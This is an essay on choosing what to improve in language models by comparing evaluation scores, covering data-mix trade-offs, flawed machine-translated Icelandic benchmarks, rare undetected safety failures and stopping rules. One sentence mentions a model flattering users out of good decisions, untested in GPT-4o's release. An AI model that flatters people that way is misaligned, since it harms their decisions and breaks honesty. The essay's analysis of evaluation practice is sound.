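Across all twelve tests, Tülu 3 trails Qwen most in mathematics, Llama most in code, and Gemma most in chat. A list of priorities based on any of these comparisons would partly reflect what Alibaba, Meta or Google chose to work on, for customers who may be quite different from the team's own. Safety would not be on any of the lists, because Tülu 3 is about 10 points ahead of all three rivals. Yet its safety score fell during the later stages of its own training, which the team can see by comparing the model with its earlier versions but not by comparing it with rivals.

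A rival's lead may also come from a stage of training that the team doesn't control. When Lambert's team fine-tuned two base models on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. A group responsible only for fine-tuning could work on that gap for a long time without closing it.

The remedy is to base targets on the model's purpose and use rivals' results to find out what is achievable. If a product needs to solve 80% of a certain kind of problem, the target should stay at 80% whether a rival solves 60% or 95%.

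### What never appears on the list

A skill that the evaluation suite doesn't test has no score, so it can't show up as the largest gap. Wei mentions that language models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests of those skills, so researchers stopped measuring them. About a tenth of the prompts that Lambert's team used for fine-tuning came from a multilingual dataset, but the suite has no multilingual test. The team deserves credit for working on something it didn't measure, but no score would have shown a later decline in the model's performance in other languages.

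Evaluation gaps affect small languages most, and filling them with machine-translated tests can make the problem worse. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 tests of Icelandic. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each example as "valid", "flawed", or "wrong or severely flawed". None of the 250 examples from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag were valid, and 20% were valid in one machine-translated version of the science test ARC. The sample from a version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted contained no severely flawed examples.

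In one question whose possible answers were countries, the correct answer, Turkey, was mistranslated as the Icelandic word for the bird. A model that knows Icelandic well could lose points on that question, and a team that trains its model to close the gap may teach it bad Icelandic. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that the danger is greater in small languages, where there is less good text to outweigh a poor benchmark's influence. Their percentages are rough, because the three raters often disagreed about how bad an example was and the sample from the translated MMLU had only 28 questions. The difference between human and machine translation is large enough to remain clear despite these limitations.

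Safety properties can also be missing because the failures are rare. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The model then scores 100%, and the list shows no gap. Other properties are hard to grade. There is no answer key for whether a model flattered someone out of a good decision, and GPT-4o's release process had no test for it.

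### Closing one gap can open another

Adding training data for one skill leaves less room for data that supports others, so improving one skill may weaken another. To measure these trade-offs, Ettinger's team trained on two deliberately lopsided mixes of 100 billion tokens and compared them with the final mix.

| Group of tests | Question-answering mix | Mathematics, code and reasoning mix | Final mix |
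|---|---|---|---|
| Science multiple choice | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Other multiple choice | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Short written answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |

Leaving out the mathematics and code data barely improved question answering, whereas leaving out the question-answering and instruction data raised mathematics and code scores by 3.5 to 6 points and lowered other scores by up to 7.8. With equal weights, the final mix scores 56.2 and the mix without question-answering and instruction data scores 55.4, so a company that sells a coding assistant might reasonably choose the latter.

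The same thing happens on a smaller scale with single data sources. Adding multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised MMLU by 3.2 points but lowered GSM8K by 1.2 and HumanEval by 1.5. Losses that small could be noise, but if a team adds ten such sources and checks each one only on the skill it was meant to improve, the losses may add up to a real one.

Improving one skill doesn't always weaken others. Removing the safety data from Tülu 3's fine-tuning mix cut the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but left most other skills about the same. For Olmo 3, including instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix improved results on all six groups of tests. A team can't tell in advance whether a change will weaken other skills, so it needs to run the whole suite on the combined mix, as in the integration tests, and keep minimum requirements for anything it isn't willing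 to lose.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported practice is to re-measure a gap on a second test before assigning people to work on it. Picking the largest gaps also selects for measurement error, so they will tend to shrink when measured again, and Tülu 3's unseen tests showed that the gain on IFEval was narrow. Re-measuring also takes little time compared with weeks of work on a fault that may not exist. The second test should use a different format as well as different questions, or it will repeat the first test's mistake.

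Weighting gaps by importance and cost is a proposal, though hard to argue with. A simple version ranks each gap by

importance × points the work is likely to recover / cost

Suppose one gap is 8 points wide, has a weight of 0.1, and the team expects to recover 4 points in four weeks. Another is 3 points wide, has a weight of 0.4, and the team expects to recover 2 points in two weeks. The first scores 0.1 weighted points per week and the second 0.4, so the smaller gap should come first. Specialist models like those of Lambert's team give a rough estimate of the recoverable points. The importance weights remain a matter of judgement, as they are in the suite itself, and neither project tested whether a formula like this leads to better models than a manager's judgement does.

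Sampling real use can find topics that the suite leaves out. The invented phone number in the App Store trial is some evidence that real use can reveal such gaps. If someone reads 500 randomly chosen conversations, a topic that makes up 1% of use will almost certainly appear, but one that makes up 0.1% has only a 39% chance. The sample will also miss people who gave up on the model, such as Icelandic speakers who left because its Icelandic was poor, so the team has to ask people who don't use the product too.

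Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that a laboratory should reserve some effort for aims it has no measure for. They cite findings that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives, when parts of the job were hard to measure. This is evidence that firms behave as their model predicts, but it doesn't show that a laboratory would build better AI models by setting aside, say, a fifth of its staff for unmeasured aims. The right share is unknown. Unmeasured work can go on for years without producing anything, so it needs some other kind of review, such as having outside experts read the results.

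Stopping rules are also only a proposal. Without one, a team can keep working on a gap long after the remaining points have stopped mattering. The simplest rule, to stop as soon as the measured gap reaches zero, is a bad one because measurement error can trigger it too early. If the true gap is 3 points and the error is 2, each measurement has about a 7% chance of showing no gap, and the chance of at least one such result over five rounds is 29%. It would be better to stop when a second test confirms that the gap is below a size agreed in advance, or when two consecutive rounds of work have failed to reduce it.

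### Taste and anecdote

Supporters of the practice can reply that all these risks are worse without measurement. If evaluation results don't guide what to work on, the choice will fall to whoever argues best or has most recently seen the model fail. People's poor record of guessing which data will help gives this reply some force. Ettinger's team kept only five of its 25 mathematics sources, though somebody must have thought each of them promising. It also tested five kinds of synthetic text from a well-known Nvidia dataset and rejected four because they did worse than natural text.

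Those results show that measurement is good at finding which data will close a gap, but not that it is equally good at finding which gap is worth closing, which is what most of the risks above concern. The choice of tests also still depends on taste. Wei observes that a room full of PhDs will probably care about mathematics, code and physics, while engineers from product backgrounds often treat user ratings as the gold standard. The two groups could each faithfully follow their own list of gaps and build different models. Measured gaps still have an advantage over anecdotes because other people can check them, including by asking who chose the tests and why.
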